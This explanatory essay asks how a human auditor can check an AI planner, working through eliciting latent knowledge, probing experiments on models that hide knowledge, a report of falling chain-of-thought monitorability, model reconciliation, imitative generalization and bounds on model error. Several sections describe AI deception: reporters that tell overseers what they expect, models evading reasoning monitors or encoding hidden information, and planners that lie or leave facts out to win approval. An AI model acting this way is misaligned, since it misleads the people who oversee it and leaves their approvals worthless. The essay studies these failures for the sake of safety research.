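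The second theorem gives no probability, so a developer can't use it to judge how much to worry. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the AI or favour the honest reporter on other grounds. But its assumptions make the auditor's job easier. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the people questioning it describe the world with the same variables, which excludes ontology mismatch, the case where their concepts don't match. They also give the evaluator a correct model of the world, an assumption they call overly optimistic. The reservoir auditor has neither shared variables nor a correct model.

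The wording of the question matters too, because they define an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable. If the auditor asks whether the inflow will be heavy, an honest planner will say no, because it puts the chance of light inflow at 70%. An auditor who acted on that answer would wrongly hold the water, so the auditor has to ask for the probability instead. Training the planner to report probabilities is harder, because each storm brings either heavy or light inflow, and developers can judge a figure like 30% only over many similar storms.

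### Looking for a penalty that separates them

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that training would produce the human simulator. One coherent situation, even an unlikely one, is enough to defeat the proposal, because they want a method that keeps working however capable the AI becomes.

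One proposal is to improve the training data by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool colleagues who are watching, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. If the operator exploits number 9 and an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90, the observer sees nothing wrong, and a reporter that copies the observer is penalized. But a reporter could avoid the penalty by copying an imagined observer who checks all 100. That reporter would fail only when the AI's tampering depends on something no human knows, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. Using AI to teach people more would reduce the number of such cases, though Christiano and colleagues don't think it would eliminate them.

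Since right answers alone don't separate the reporters, the next step is to add *regularizers*, which penalize a reporter for how it arrives at its answers. The simplest one penalizes complexity. The human simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours. The breaker replies that the dictionary can grow while the human model stays the same size. If the predictor represents a room as rigid bodies, the dictionary entry for "how many people are here?" is short. If it represents the room as atoms or fields, the entry may become longer than a model of a human observer. So the penalty would stop working as the planner's model grew more different from the auditor's, which is when the auditor would need it most.

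A cleverer penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. For example, a robber might put a fake picture in front of the camera and steal the diamond, and the picture might rip long afterwards. A direct translator can answer "the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. A human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed the whole video, because a human would learn of the theft only from the rip. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for relying on results that come late in the computation.

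The breaker responds with a more careful robber, who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. When he tampers with it, the predictor hasn't yet computed whether a theft will happen, but it is already clear that the human will believe the diamond is safe. Suppose a reporter answers "safe" as soon as it can show that *either* the diamond will be safe *or* the human will think so. It would finish earlier than an honest reporter, so the penalty would favor it.

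In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions. The prizes went to proposals that overcame every counterexample published by then. The Center then gave new counterexamples to the main families of proposals, including the winning ones.

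One winner proposed that a reporter's answers should change smoothly. Suppose a robber raises a false screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts in almost the same way. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then suddenly says that all is well, so a penalty on sudden changes would count against it. But the penalty requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the natural one is the change in the predictor's internal state. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as something like a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" is a tiny internal change that corresponds to a big change in the world. The direct translator's answers would then change suddenly, and the penalty would count against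 it instead.

The largest group of winning proposals would have rewarded the reporter for being useful to a second AI, such as one that tries to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. True answers seem likely to be the most useful, but a dishonest reporter could pass on the same information in code through its choice of wording. The better proposals restricted the wording, but the Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could still encode information in answers the human can't check.

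### What the experiments found

None of this shows that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would be honest, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on. Whether it would be is partly an empirical question.

The early experiments looked inside language models for signs of whether a statement is true. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a method that learns without being given correct answers. It searches the model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers, for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to about one, as a measure of truth should. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested this method and several others against a harder standard.

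The researchers started with eight open models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy of each on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular systematic mistake if it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the model accepts sums whose first digit is one too high when the name is "Bob". The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read the model's activations, on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. An auditor would be in much the same position, because they could confirm the model's answers only on easy, honest cases but would need the truth on hard, dishonest ones.

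A probe's score is the chance that it rates a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that tracked Bob's answers scored 0.53 on his hard questions, while one trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of that gap, for a score of nearly 0.8. When the questions were no harder than those in training, it recovered 89%. The method from Burns and colleagues recovered 54% when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from all the questions at once, as its inventors intended. Probes generalised best from the middle layers and became less predictable closer to the output.

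Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learns the model's usual activity on Alice's easy questions and flags anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with a score of 0.95, so it was detecting more than difficulty. A detector like this could warn the reservoir auditor that something was off about the spillway plan, but it wouldn't show that the problem was the foundations.

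Later experiments used models trained to hide something. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They could recover the word both by clever questioning and by examining the model's internals. A few months later, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but wouldn't admit to knowing the user's gender. The researchers judged each technique by whether it helped a second AI, acting as auditor, to guess the secret. In the best techniques, the researchers wrote the opening words of the model's reply, and the model revealed the secret as it continued. These techniques didn't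 require looking inside the model.

*MechELK* (2026) instead examines the model's internals. It locates the parts of a model that seem to carry a piece of knowledge, tests whether they cause the model's behaviour, and then amplifies them. It reports finding hidden knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. That figure covers only cases already known to be bad, so it doesn't measure how often the method would raise a false alarm about a good plan.

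These test cases differ from plan checking in several ways. The researchers knew the hidden fact, and in most cases they had planted it. Bob's errors follow a fixed rule, and a secret word is a single item, whereas the damage to the foundations is one of many consequences of an action nobody has taken yet. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) partly addresses this by studying models that hold back knowledge because of censorship, which is less artificial than planting a secret, but the censored facts are still about the present or the past.

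The nearest thing to the SmartVault is *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). It provides four sets of texts, each with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. It also provides a model that predicts those measurements well. When every measurement is positive, a detection method has to decide whether the outcome really happened or something interfered with the measurements. The method can learn from a trusted set of examples in which people understand the actions well enough to rule out tampering. Roger and colleagues thought both the techniques and the datasets could be improved a lot.

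A more important difference for a planner that searches is that, in most of these experiments, nobody looked for inputs that would fool the probe. Suppose a probe catches 95% of the plans that look good and do harm. If the search turns up 1,000 such plans, about 50 will get past the probe, and a planner rewarded for approval will propose one of those. Something similar may happen even without a search, since the probe that Wen and colleagues tried failed on models that had merely adapted to their evaluators.

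### A supervisor that shares the planner's weights

Developers could train the planner and its supervisor together as one network, instead of questioning a finished planner from outside. Christiano has described a simple version in which the network has two outputs. One proposes plans, and the other answers questions about what a plan would do, such as "If we open the spillway, what will happen to the seepage under the dam?" A person judges a plan by asking the second output about it, and judges an answer by questioning that output further and comparing the answer with alternatives. Both outputs learn from the same data, so if the planner runs a flood simulation, the supervisor gets the result too.

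The appeal is that the supervisor keeps up with the planner, because when training improves the planner's grasp of dams, it changes internal computations that the supervisor also uses. This addresses the worry that a supervisor trained on one-day plans will approve a bad ten-year plan. The planner can't have practised on ten-year plans either. If it learned to handle them by deductive reasoning, or by running its one-day predictions many times over, the supervisor could learn to do the same. Christiano challenges sceptics to name something that would let the planner generalise but not the supervisor.

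One possible failure, the one Christiano says he works on, is that the planner uses something the network represents while the supervisor's answers ignore it. He is optimistic because the supervisor can always report what the network represents, so training will settle on another behavior only if it scores better. But people assign the scores, and if the person asking about seepage is confident that the spillway is sound, "no change" may score better than an accurate answer. Sharing weights doesn't rule this out, because the human simulator also has access to the planner's knowledge.

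A planner may also come to depend on things outside its weights, such as notes it has written, tools, or other AI systems it has set up. The supervisor can see these but may not understand them. Christiano answers that the supervisor can give a low reward to any use of a tool that helps the planner act without helping people understand the consequences. This works only if the supervisor recognises such uses before seeing their results.

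Two methods try related ideas on language models. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows. Earlier work had found that models explain their own computations better than other models can, and the persona has direct access to the model's internal states. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) is designed for a model that will learn about its evaluator and try to take advantage of this. During training, developers tell the model how good the current oversight is, which varies from poor to strong. After training, they ask it to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. If this works, the human simulator will simulate someone who is never fooled. But the model has never trained with such an evaluator, so it has to extrapolate from the better ones it trained with, and it may miss a fact that none of them knew, like the weakness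 of the foundations.

### Reading the planner's reasoning

A planner built on a language model often writes out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. If the reservoir planner writes "heavy inflow about 30%, so holding is too risky", the auditor can read the probability they need. As long as developers don't reward this reasoning for looking good, training is less likely to fit it to the auditor's beliefs. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes monitoring this text as one way companies check that AI agents aren't taking unauthorised actions.

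Monitoring a model's chain of thought became less dependable in 2026. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, the model's documentation reported a "substantial decrease" in how well its chain of thought could be monitored, compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the definition of monitorability used, which is the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI measured this both with and without giving the model a reason to evade the monitor.

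OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It says the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning encoded in ordinary-looking text, so it suggests that the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

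That would somewhat reassure someone worried about an elaborate plot, but it would reassure a plan auditor less. A hydrologist may glance at a drawing and know that a spillway is unsafe without reasoning through any steps, and a model might reach the same conclusion without writing anything down. The tests also look for signs of misbehaviour, but a planner whose reward ignores repair bills could recommend the spillway without breaking any rule. Its chain of thought would help the auditor only if it happened to mention the foundations.

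Astra may do part of its reasoning without words. Fortune, following a report in The Information, describes a design that runs the model's computation in loops, so that it takes some steps without expressing them in natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said OpenAI had limited the looping.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model doesn't write out any reasoning that forecasters could read. To audit a planner like that, an auditor would have to work from its activations, and researchers have begun training separate models to translate activations into plain-language answers. The training answers have to come from cases people already understand, so the translator could learn either to translate the activations or to give the answers people would have reached without it.

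## Can the planner pass its model on to the auditor?

The planner could correct the auditor's model, which questioning the planner's model leaves unchanged. An auditor who knew about the weak foundations and the real chance of heavy inflow would rank the three plans correctly without trusting the planner's ranking. Such corrections are easiest to pass on when there are few of them and both sides can state them in the same words. The reservoir case meets both conditions, because the auditor needs only two factual corrections and already understands what foundations and probabilities are.

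### The smallest correction that works

Model reconciliation, the remedy that Chakraborti and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats an explanation as a set of corrections to the human's model. Each correction changes one item to match the planner's model, such as a fact about the starting situation, a precondition of an action or an action's cost. The planner starts with a plan that is the best one in its own model. An explanation is *complete* if, after the corrections, the plan is also the best one in the human's model. If D is the set of all differences between the two models, a complete explanation is a subset E of D for which

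V_A+E(π) ≥ V_A+E(π′) for every alternative plan π′,

where V_A+E is the value under the auditor's model once it includes the corrections in E. The planner looks for the smallest such subset, because long explanations are harder to take in.

The reservoir has two differences, so the planner could give the auditor four possible sets of corrections:

| What the planner tells the auditor | Hold the water | Release water now | Open the old spillway | Auditor's choice |
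|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | −5 | 8 | Spillway |
| The spillway flow damages the foundations | 4.5 | −5 | −40 | Hold |
| Heavy inflow has a 30% chance | −23 | −5 | 8 | Spillway |
| Both | −23 | −5 | −40 | Release |

The auditor ranks the release first only after hearing both corrections, so the smallest complete explanation contains both. Hearing only about the foundations helps the auditor somewhat, since they hold the water (really worth −23) and leave the spillway shut (−40). Hearing only about the storm changes nothing.

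Releasing beats holding whenever the chance of heavy inflow is above 15/110, or about 14%, so the auditor doesn't need the exact figure of 30%. Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to match the planner's model, which means their planner would have to report 30%. But "more than 14%" follows from 30% and is easier to defend, because a second forecaster who put the chance at only 20% would still confirm it.

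To find the smallest explanation, the planner starts from the human's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, until its plan is the best one under the corrected model. Each trial requires solving a planning problem to check whether another plan is better. Two differences between the planner's model and the human's give only four models to search, but ten give 1,024.

Chakraborti and colleagues tried this on three standard test problems, after randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the human's copy of the model. Two or three corrections out of ten were enough in a block-stacking problem, and one or two out of ten were enough in a planetary rover problem. A logistics problem needed at least four out of five. The search time grew exponentially with the number of differences. For one block-stacking task, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours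 with ten.

A complete explanation can also stop working when the human learns another true fact. The warehouse robot's tucking action also makes it crouch, but the human thinks that tucking only moves the arm and that the robot can drive without tucking its arm or crouching. If the robot tells them that driving requires a tucked arm, its plan makes sense to them. But if they then learn that driving also requires a crouch, the plan seems to lack a step, because they still don't know that tucking makes the robot crouch.

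Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if the plan remains best whichever of the remaining differences between the two models the human learns about later. For the robot, the shortest monotonic explanation is that driving requires a crouch and that tucking produces one. The planner finds it by starting from its own model and searching for the largest set of errors that the human can safely keep. Monotonic explanations for the block-stacking tasks contained three to five corrections and took the program between 5 and 18 minutes to find. They would be worth the wait for a reservoir operator, because someone who approves a release without one might learn something new and reverse the decision halfway through the storm.

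### Trying it on people

The 2017 tests had no human participants. In 2018 Chakraborti and colleagues ran two experiments based on a search-and-rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building has an up-to-date map and its commander outside has an old one, so a sensible route can look absurd to the commander. A correction is a mark on the commander's map that shows, for example, where rubble blocks a corridor.

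In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot and explained given routes by marking up the commander's map. Twelve had to show that the route would work and was the best one, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most produced the same kind of minimal explanation as the algorithm. Participants generally agreed that correcting the map was necessary but were less sure that it was sufficient. Many added written comments, and some compared the cost of the route with that of an alternative the commander might have had in mind.

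In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 routes was the best available or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for each explanation they asked for. Those who asked for explanations judged the routes correctly in the large majority of cases, even on the maps where a shorter type of explanation showed that the route would work but not that it was the best. Most of them also strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

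It's hard to tell what the growth in trust means for an auditor, because every explanation in the game was true. The researchers told players that they would lose 400 points for accepting a route that couldn't be carried out, but no such route appeared. People can evidently use honest corrections marked on a map, but the experiments didn't test whether they would notice a dishonest one.

### Finding out what the auditor believes

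The planner in these studies had an exact copy of the human's model, but nobody will have an exact copy of the reservoir auditor's. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) extends reconciliation to uncertain settings, but still assumes that the planner has an approximation of the human's model. An example from the paper shows why the planner needs one. Someone believes that *a* is false, and that if *a* is true then *b* is true. To convince them of *b*, the planner must add *a* to their beliefs and remove the belief that *a* is false. At the reservoir, *a* could be "the flow will damage the foundations" and *b* "the spillway should stay shut". If the auditor believes the foundations are sound because of an old inspection report, the planner has to know about the report and explain what was wrong with it.

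*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) describes several ways to relax the assumption that the planner knows the auditor's model. A planner with a list of models the auditor might hold can choose corrections that work for all of them. For example, it would mention the foundations even if the auditor may already know about them, which adds a sentence to the explanation. The same approach works when several people with different beliefs have to approve a plan. A planner can also estimate the auditor's model from the alternative they ask about. For example, an auditor who asks "Why not just hold the water?" probably underestimates the storm.

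*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) presents a method for explaining plans without writing down the human's model. The method learns from people's feedback on individual actions to predict whether someone given a certain piece of information would find a step understandable. The planner then searches for information that would make its steps understandable.

The auditor can also start the exchange by asking questions about the plan. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans from three planning problems and collected 168 questions about them. About 90% compared something in the plan with an alternative, and the most common question was why the plan included a certain action at all. Their system turns the user's alternative into a constraint, plans again under it and shows the two plans side by side. If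 the auditor asks why the planner doesn't hold the water, the system would find the best plan that holds it and report a value of −23, against −5 for the release. If the auditor then asks about the spillway, it would report −40. The planner doesn't need to know the auditor's beliefs, because the auditor's questions lead to the points where the models disagree.

Those figures all come from the planner's model, so the auditor can learn from them how far apart the two models are, but not which is right. Krarup and colleagues accept that a user may finish the exchange convinced that the user's own plan is better than any the planner produced.

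Sometimes the result that needs explaining is that no plan exists. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) studies systems that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a gate that someone opens or shuts while water rises behind it. One of its test cases is a water-level monitoring system. When the goal is impossible but the human can't see why, Sarwar's method looks for a small set of constraints that can't all hold at once but could if any one were dropped. It then corrects the human's model on those points. Sarwar also warns that a planner's failure to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists, because no general method can settle the question for such systems. A reservoir auditor should therefore want a proof, or at least a thorough search, before accepting that nothing better than the release is possible.

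### True corrections that mislead

A weakness of model reconciliation as a tool for oversight is that it corrects the auditor's errors only where they make the planner's proposal look bad. Suppose the planner prefers the spillway because its objective ignores repair bills, and the auditor prefers the spillway too. The smallest complete explanation is then empty, and the auditor opens the spillway without hearing about the foundations. The method can prevent false rejections, but it doesn't stop the auditor from approving a harmful plan that already looks good. To prevent that, the planner would have to look for corrections that would turn the auditor against its plan, and a planner rewarded for approval would learn not to look for them.

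A planner can also mislead using only true statements. Suppose it plans to hold the water because its objective places a very high value on stored water. It tells the auditor that the spillway would damage the foundations and doesn't mention the storm. As the second row of the table shows, the auditor then thinks holding is the best choice and values it at 4.5, when it is really worth −23. Requiring a monotonic explanation would prevent this, because the auditor would stop favoring holding after learning that heavy inflow has a 30% chance. But to confirm that an explanation is monotonic, the auditor would have to know all the differences the planner left out, which amounts to knowing the planner's whole model.

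The planner could also lie outright. Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017 that without the rule that corrections must match the planner's model, the planner could offer explanations that its own model shows to be false. They saw ethical concerns in this, but also research problems about white lies. Their 2020 survey cites two 2019 papers that dropped the rule and used the reconciliation process to generate false explanations. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) discuss when and how an agent can lie, and warn that AI systems able to manipulate people's mental models could make today's deepfakes seem tame.

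A search for the shortest explanation can favour lying. An honest planner needs two corrections to get the release approved, but a dishonest one could do it by inventing a single order from the regulator that forbids the other two options. A planner that knows the auditor's model well enough to choose the most helpful correction can also use that knowledge to choose the most convincing lie.

The learned version of the method could mislead people without anyone intending it. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that once a planner learns which explanations satisfy people, it may give those explanations whether or not they are true. This is much like the failure of the human simulator, which tells people what they would have concluded anyway, but here the planner would learn which new beliefs people are willing to adopt.

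An honest planner can still mislead the auditor if its model is wrong. If the true chance of heavy inflow had been 5%, an honest planner that put it at 30% would have talked the auditor out of a correct belief. Their agreement would then be worthless as a check, since both would be using the same mistaken model. Chakraborti and colleagues allow the human to correct the planner's model in response, and suggest that where nobody knows the truth, the two sides could consider a range of models and narrow it down in dialogue. That would help more with the foundations, which the auditor may know something about from inspections, than with the storm.

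### Knowledge that people don't have

Reconciliation lists the differences between two models, so both have to contain the same kinds of items. Krarup and colleagues also require the user and the planner to share names for actions, objects and conditions. Sreedharan and colleagues write that explanation requires a shared vocabulary, and that systems which learn from data often develop internal representations that don't translate directly into human terms.

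The reservoir's 30% could be like this. The auditor knows what the number means, but the planner's only basis for it may be a pattern in thousands of past storms that hydrologists have never described. To understand why it is 30%, rather than take it on trust, the auditor would have to learn something that no person yet knows.

Christiano and colleagues consider how people might catch up with an AI in this way. They represent both the AI's model and the human's as Bayes nets, networks of variables (such as "rainfall", "soil moisture" and "inflow") with probabilities that describe how each depends on others. The corrections discussed so far change the probabilities in the human's network, but catching up may require new variables.

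Christiano and colleagues first suggest that AI systems help people do science, in the broad sense of proposing hypotheses, running experiments, weighing arguments and learning from books. People would then understand more of what the predictor understands, and could give correct answers in more of the cases used to train a reporter. But the assistants might be untrustworthy. Several proposals try to avoid this by training assistants only on tasks that can be broken down repeatedly until a person can check the smallest parts directly. Christiano and colleagues doubt that such methods are ready, but they assume for the sake of argument that the assistants work well and report honestly.

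Even then, Christiano and colleagues argue, training may outpace science. A predictor acquires its knowledge through gradient descent, an automatic procedure that adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its prediction errors, whereas scientists add to their knowledge by making changes they understand. There is no reason to expect the two processes to find the same things with the same effort. In Christiano and colleagues' example, a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does could easily cost much more to train than a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

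The amount of extra computation matters because the method is meant to add only a little to what building the AI would take without it. Otherwise, developers would have a strong incentive not to use it. With a fixed amount of computation, people and their assistants would reach the best understanding science could give them, but the predictor would understand more. A reporter that copied those better-informed people would still miss tampering that depends on facts they hadn't discovered.

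Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this argument only shows what could happen. They allow that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. In hurricane forecasting, training did get ahead of scientists, but that doesn't settle whether scientists could work out the reasons behind DeepMind's predictions, or how much work that would take.

### Searching for the best thing to teach

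If gradient descent finds knowledge more efficiently than science does, people could use a similar search to decide what to learn. *Imitative generalization* is a speculative proposal for doing that. Developers first define a large set of possible additions to the human's model. They then train a system to predict what a person, helped by AI assistants, would forecast if they accepted a given addition. Finally, they search for the addition that leads to the best forecasts, penalizing additions that people initially find implausible.

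One way to score an addition z is

score(z) = log P(z) + the sum, over past cases, of log P(what happened | what people knew beforehand, z),

where P(z) is how plausible people found the addition before seeing the data, and the other probabilities are the forecasts they would make after accepting it. Suppose there are records of 40 storms like the one approaching, and 12 of them brought heavy inflow. With the auditor's current figure of 5%, the sum is 12 × ln 0.05 + 28 × ln 0.95, or about −37.4. With an addition that raises the figure to 30%, it is about −24.4. The gap of 13 means that the addition makes the records about 420,000 times more probable. It would win unless the auditor had thought it more than 420,000 times less plausible than their current view. The auditor would end up with 30% as their own forecast, backed by evidence they accept, and not as a number from the planner.

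The search can find only additions that improve forecasts of the recorded data. If nobody has opened the old spillway since its foundations weakened, and no gauge measures seepage there, an addition about the foundations won't improve any forecast. The auditor would then keep their prior opinion that the spillway is sound.

Christiano and colleagues raise an objection that would remain even if the method's considerable practical difficulties were solved. They hope the search will add to a person's model while leaving the familiar parts intact, for example by adding facts about how transistors behave to a model that still contains diamonds and robbers. But the search selects for accurate predictions, and the most accurate model may not contain diamonds or robbers at all, which would be a severe case of ontology mismatch.

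A reservoir auditor who adopted such a model might predict every gauge reading for the next month and still not know whether the dam was safe, because nothing in the model corresponds to "the dam" or "safe". The model might also keep familiar labels but change their meanings, so that a variable called "damage" tracks something slightly different from damage. That would be worse if the auditor didn't notice.

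The usual examples of a mismatch between human and AI concepts come from physics, where people think in terms of solid objects and an AI thinks in terms of atoms or vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues think these examples are useful but unlikely, and suspect that science would handle them unusually well. They are somewhat more concerned about an AI that predicts society from large-scale patterns without representing what individual people believe or want. They worry most about messy mismatches that people wouldn't recognise as abstractions. Large language models are their example, because researchers recognise some of the structures inside these models but not many others, though they add that the models may mostly use human concepts that researchers haven't identified yet.

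They see some hope of overcoming the mismatch, because understanding a finished model may be much easier than discovering it. They compare it to being given the code of the simulation we live in by the aliens who run it. Working out the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, we could watch the simulation run, see which parts correspond to tables and people, and perhaps understand it in a few years, because the right correspondence would "click into place".

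Christiano and colleagues, though, want an account of how people would recognise the right correspondence for *any* model they might be given, precise enough to train a reporter with. Without one, they still have a model that predicts very well and no reliable way to get answers about diamonds from it. World models written as readable programs would at least be easier to watch.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

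Chess offers some evidence on whether people can learn concepts that an AI found first. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack and then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" treats a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. The direction distinguishes positions where the concept applies from positions where it doesn't, or a line of play that AlphaZero prefers from one it rejects. The researchers then filtered the candidate concepts for those that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they gave example positions to another network that hadn't learned it and checked whether that network then chose better moves in new positions involving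 the concept. To test whether it was new, they checked whether it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

Four grandmasters took part in the last stage. They first solved puzzles chosen to illustrate the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. They learned from examples, much as chess players usually do, and didn't need a definition of each concept in words.

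Four players are too few to estimate how large the effect would be for others. The study compared each player's later results with their earlier ones, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this sort of puzzle. It also counted AlphaZero's choice as the right answer, which is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero has proved its strength by winning. But an auditor benefits from learning to agree with the planner only if there is some independent reason to think the planner is right.

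Chess also avoids most of the problem of ontology mismatch, because AlphaZero and the grandmasters share the same board, rules and goal. A player who doubts a new idea can try it out in a hundred games. The teachability filter also removed the concepts that were hardest to pass on. The study therefore shows that some of an AI's knowledge can reach experts, but not how much. For a dam, a filter might discard the hard cases, and the auditor wouldn't have a hundred storms to practise on.

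### Learning from a model without letting it act

If people can learn what a model knows, they may not need it to propose plans. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes a proposal called *microscope AI*, in which people use a model as an instrument for looking at the world and do the planning themselves. The idea is associated with Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. Developers train a model only to predict data, inspect its internals to check that it isn't pursuing goals of its own, and study what it has learned. They then use that knowledge to make better decisions.

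The main attraction is that nothing searches for plans that people will approve. The reservoir operator would study a flood model, learn which conditions lead to heavy inflow, and draw up their own plan. That plan could still be bad, and the operator would still tend to overrate whichever plan they rated highest, but no AI planner would exploit the gaps in what they know.

Hubinger judges proposals partly by whether they can compete, which depends on how much more the system would cost to train and whether it could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. A microscope is suited to slow decisions, such as revising a dam's operating rules each year. It's a poor fit for adjusting the gates minute by minute, where an AI that acts directly would be faster.

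Microscope AI also requires developers to read a model's internals well. Discussing a different proposal, Hubinger doubts that inspection tools would expose a model that was actively trying to deceive its developers. Training a model only to predict should make deception less likely, but developers would still have to check for it. Even with a passive model, people would have to find the relevant knowledge and put it into terms they can use, so they would face the same ontology mismatch. The reservoir operator would plan with what they had extracted. If they had studied the model's inflow predictions and never thought to look at what it had learned about seepage, they would still open the spillway.

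## Can the auditor limit how much the difference matters?

The reservoir operator auditing the plan may never learn what the planner knows about storms and seepage, but they can assume that their own model is wrong and work out how much harm its errors could do. If the plan is acceptable even when their predictions are off by as much as they plausibly could be, they can approve it without relying on the planner's reports. To check this, they need to know how large the errors in single predictions can be and how those errors affect the estimated value of a whole plan. A rule for the second step has existed for more than twenty years, but the size of the errors is hard to establish.

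### How small errors add up over a plan

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published the rule, the *simulation lemma*, in 2002. It measures error by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. The distance is 0 if the models give every event the same probability and 1 if no outcome is possible under both. The auditor's 5% and the planner's 30% probabilities of heavy inflow are 0.25 apart.

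Suppose that, for every state and action, the two models' predictions of the next state are at most e apart. A plan runs for H steps and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each one. To see how far apart its two values can be, imagine running the plan in both models side by side:

1. Both runs start in the same state, so they earn the same first reward.
2. The two predictions of the next state have at least 1 − e of their probability in common. One can therefore match the runs so that they move to the same state with a chance of at least 1 − e, and part with a chance of at most e.
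3. After t steps, the chance that the runs have parted is at most t × e.
4. Runs that are still together earn the same reward, and runs that have parted earn rewards that differ by at most 1. The expected rewards after t steps therefore differ by at most t × e.

Adding up these differences for all H rewards gives

|V_A(π) − V_P(π)| ≤ e × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = e × H(H − 1)/2.

With e = 0.01, the two values of a ten-step plan differ by at most 0.45 out of a possible 10. For a hundred-step plan, the limit is 49.5 out of 100, even though each prediction is nearly right.

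*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the standard proof overcounts, because it keeps adding e for runs that have already diverged. The chance that the runs are still together after t steps is at least (1 − e)^t, so the limit falls to H − (1 − (1 − e)^H)/e.

| Steps | Most the plan can earn | Limit from the simulation lemma (e = 0.01) | Limit from Lobel and Parr (e = 0.01) |
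|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

On the thousand-step plan, the older limit is five times the most reward the plan could get, so it is no use to the auditor. The newer one is not much more useful, and nobody can improve on it without knowing more about the models. Lobel and Parr prove this with a world that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and a model of it that has a chance e at each step of falling into a state that gives no reward from then on. The difference between the plan's value in the world and its value in the model is exactly the newer limit. For a dam, this would be the difference between a structure that can't fail and one that has a 1% chance each day of failing permanently.

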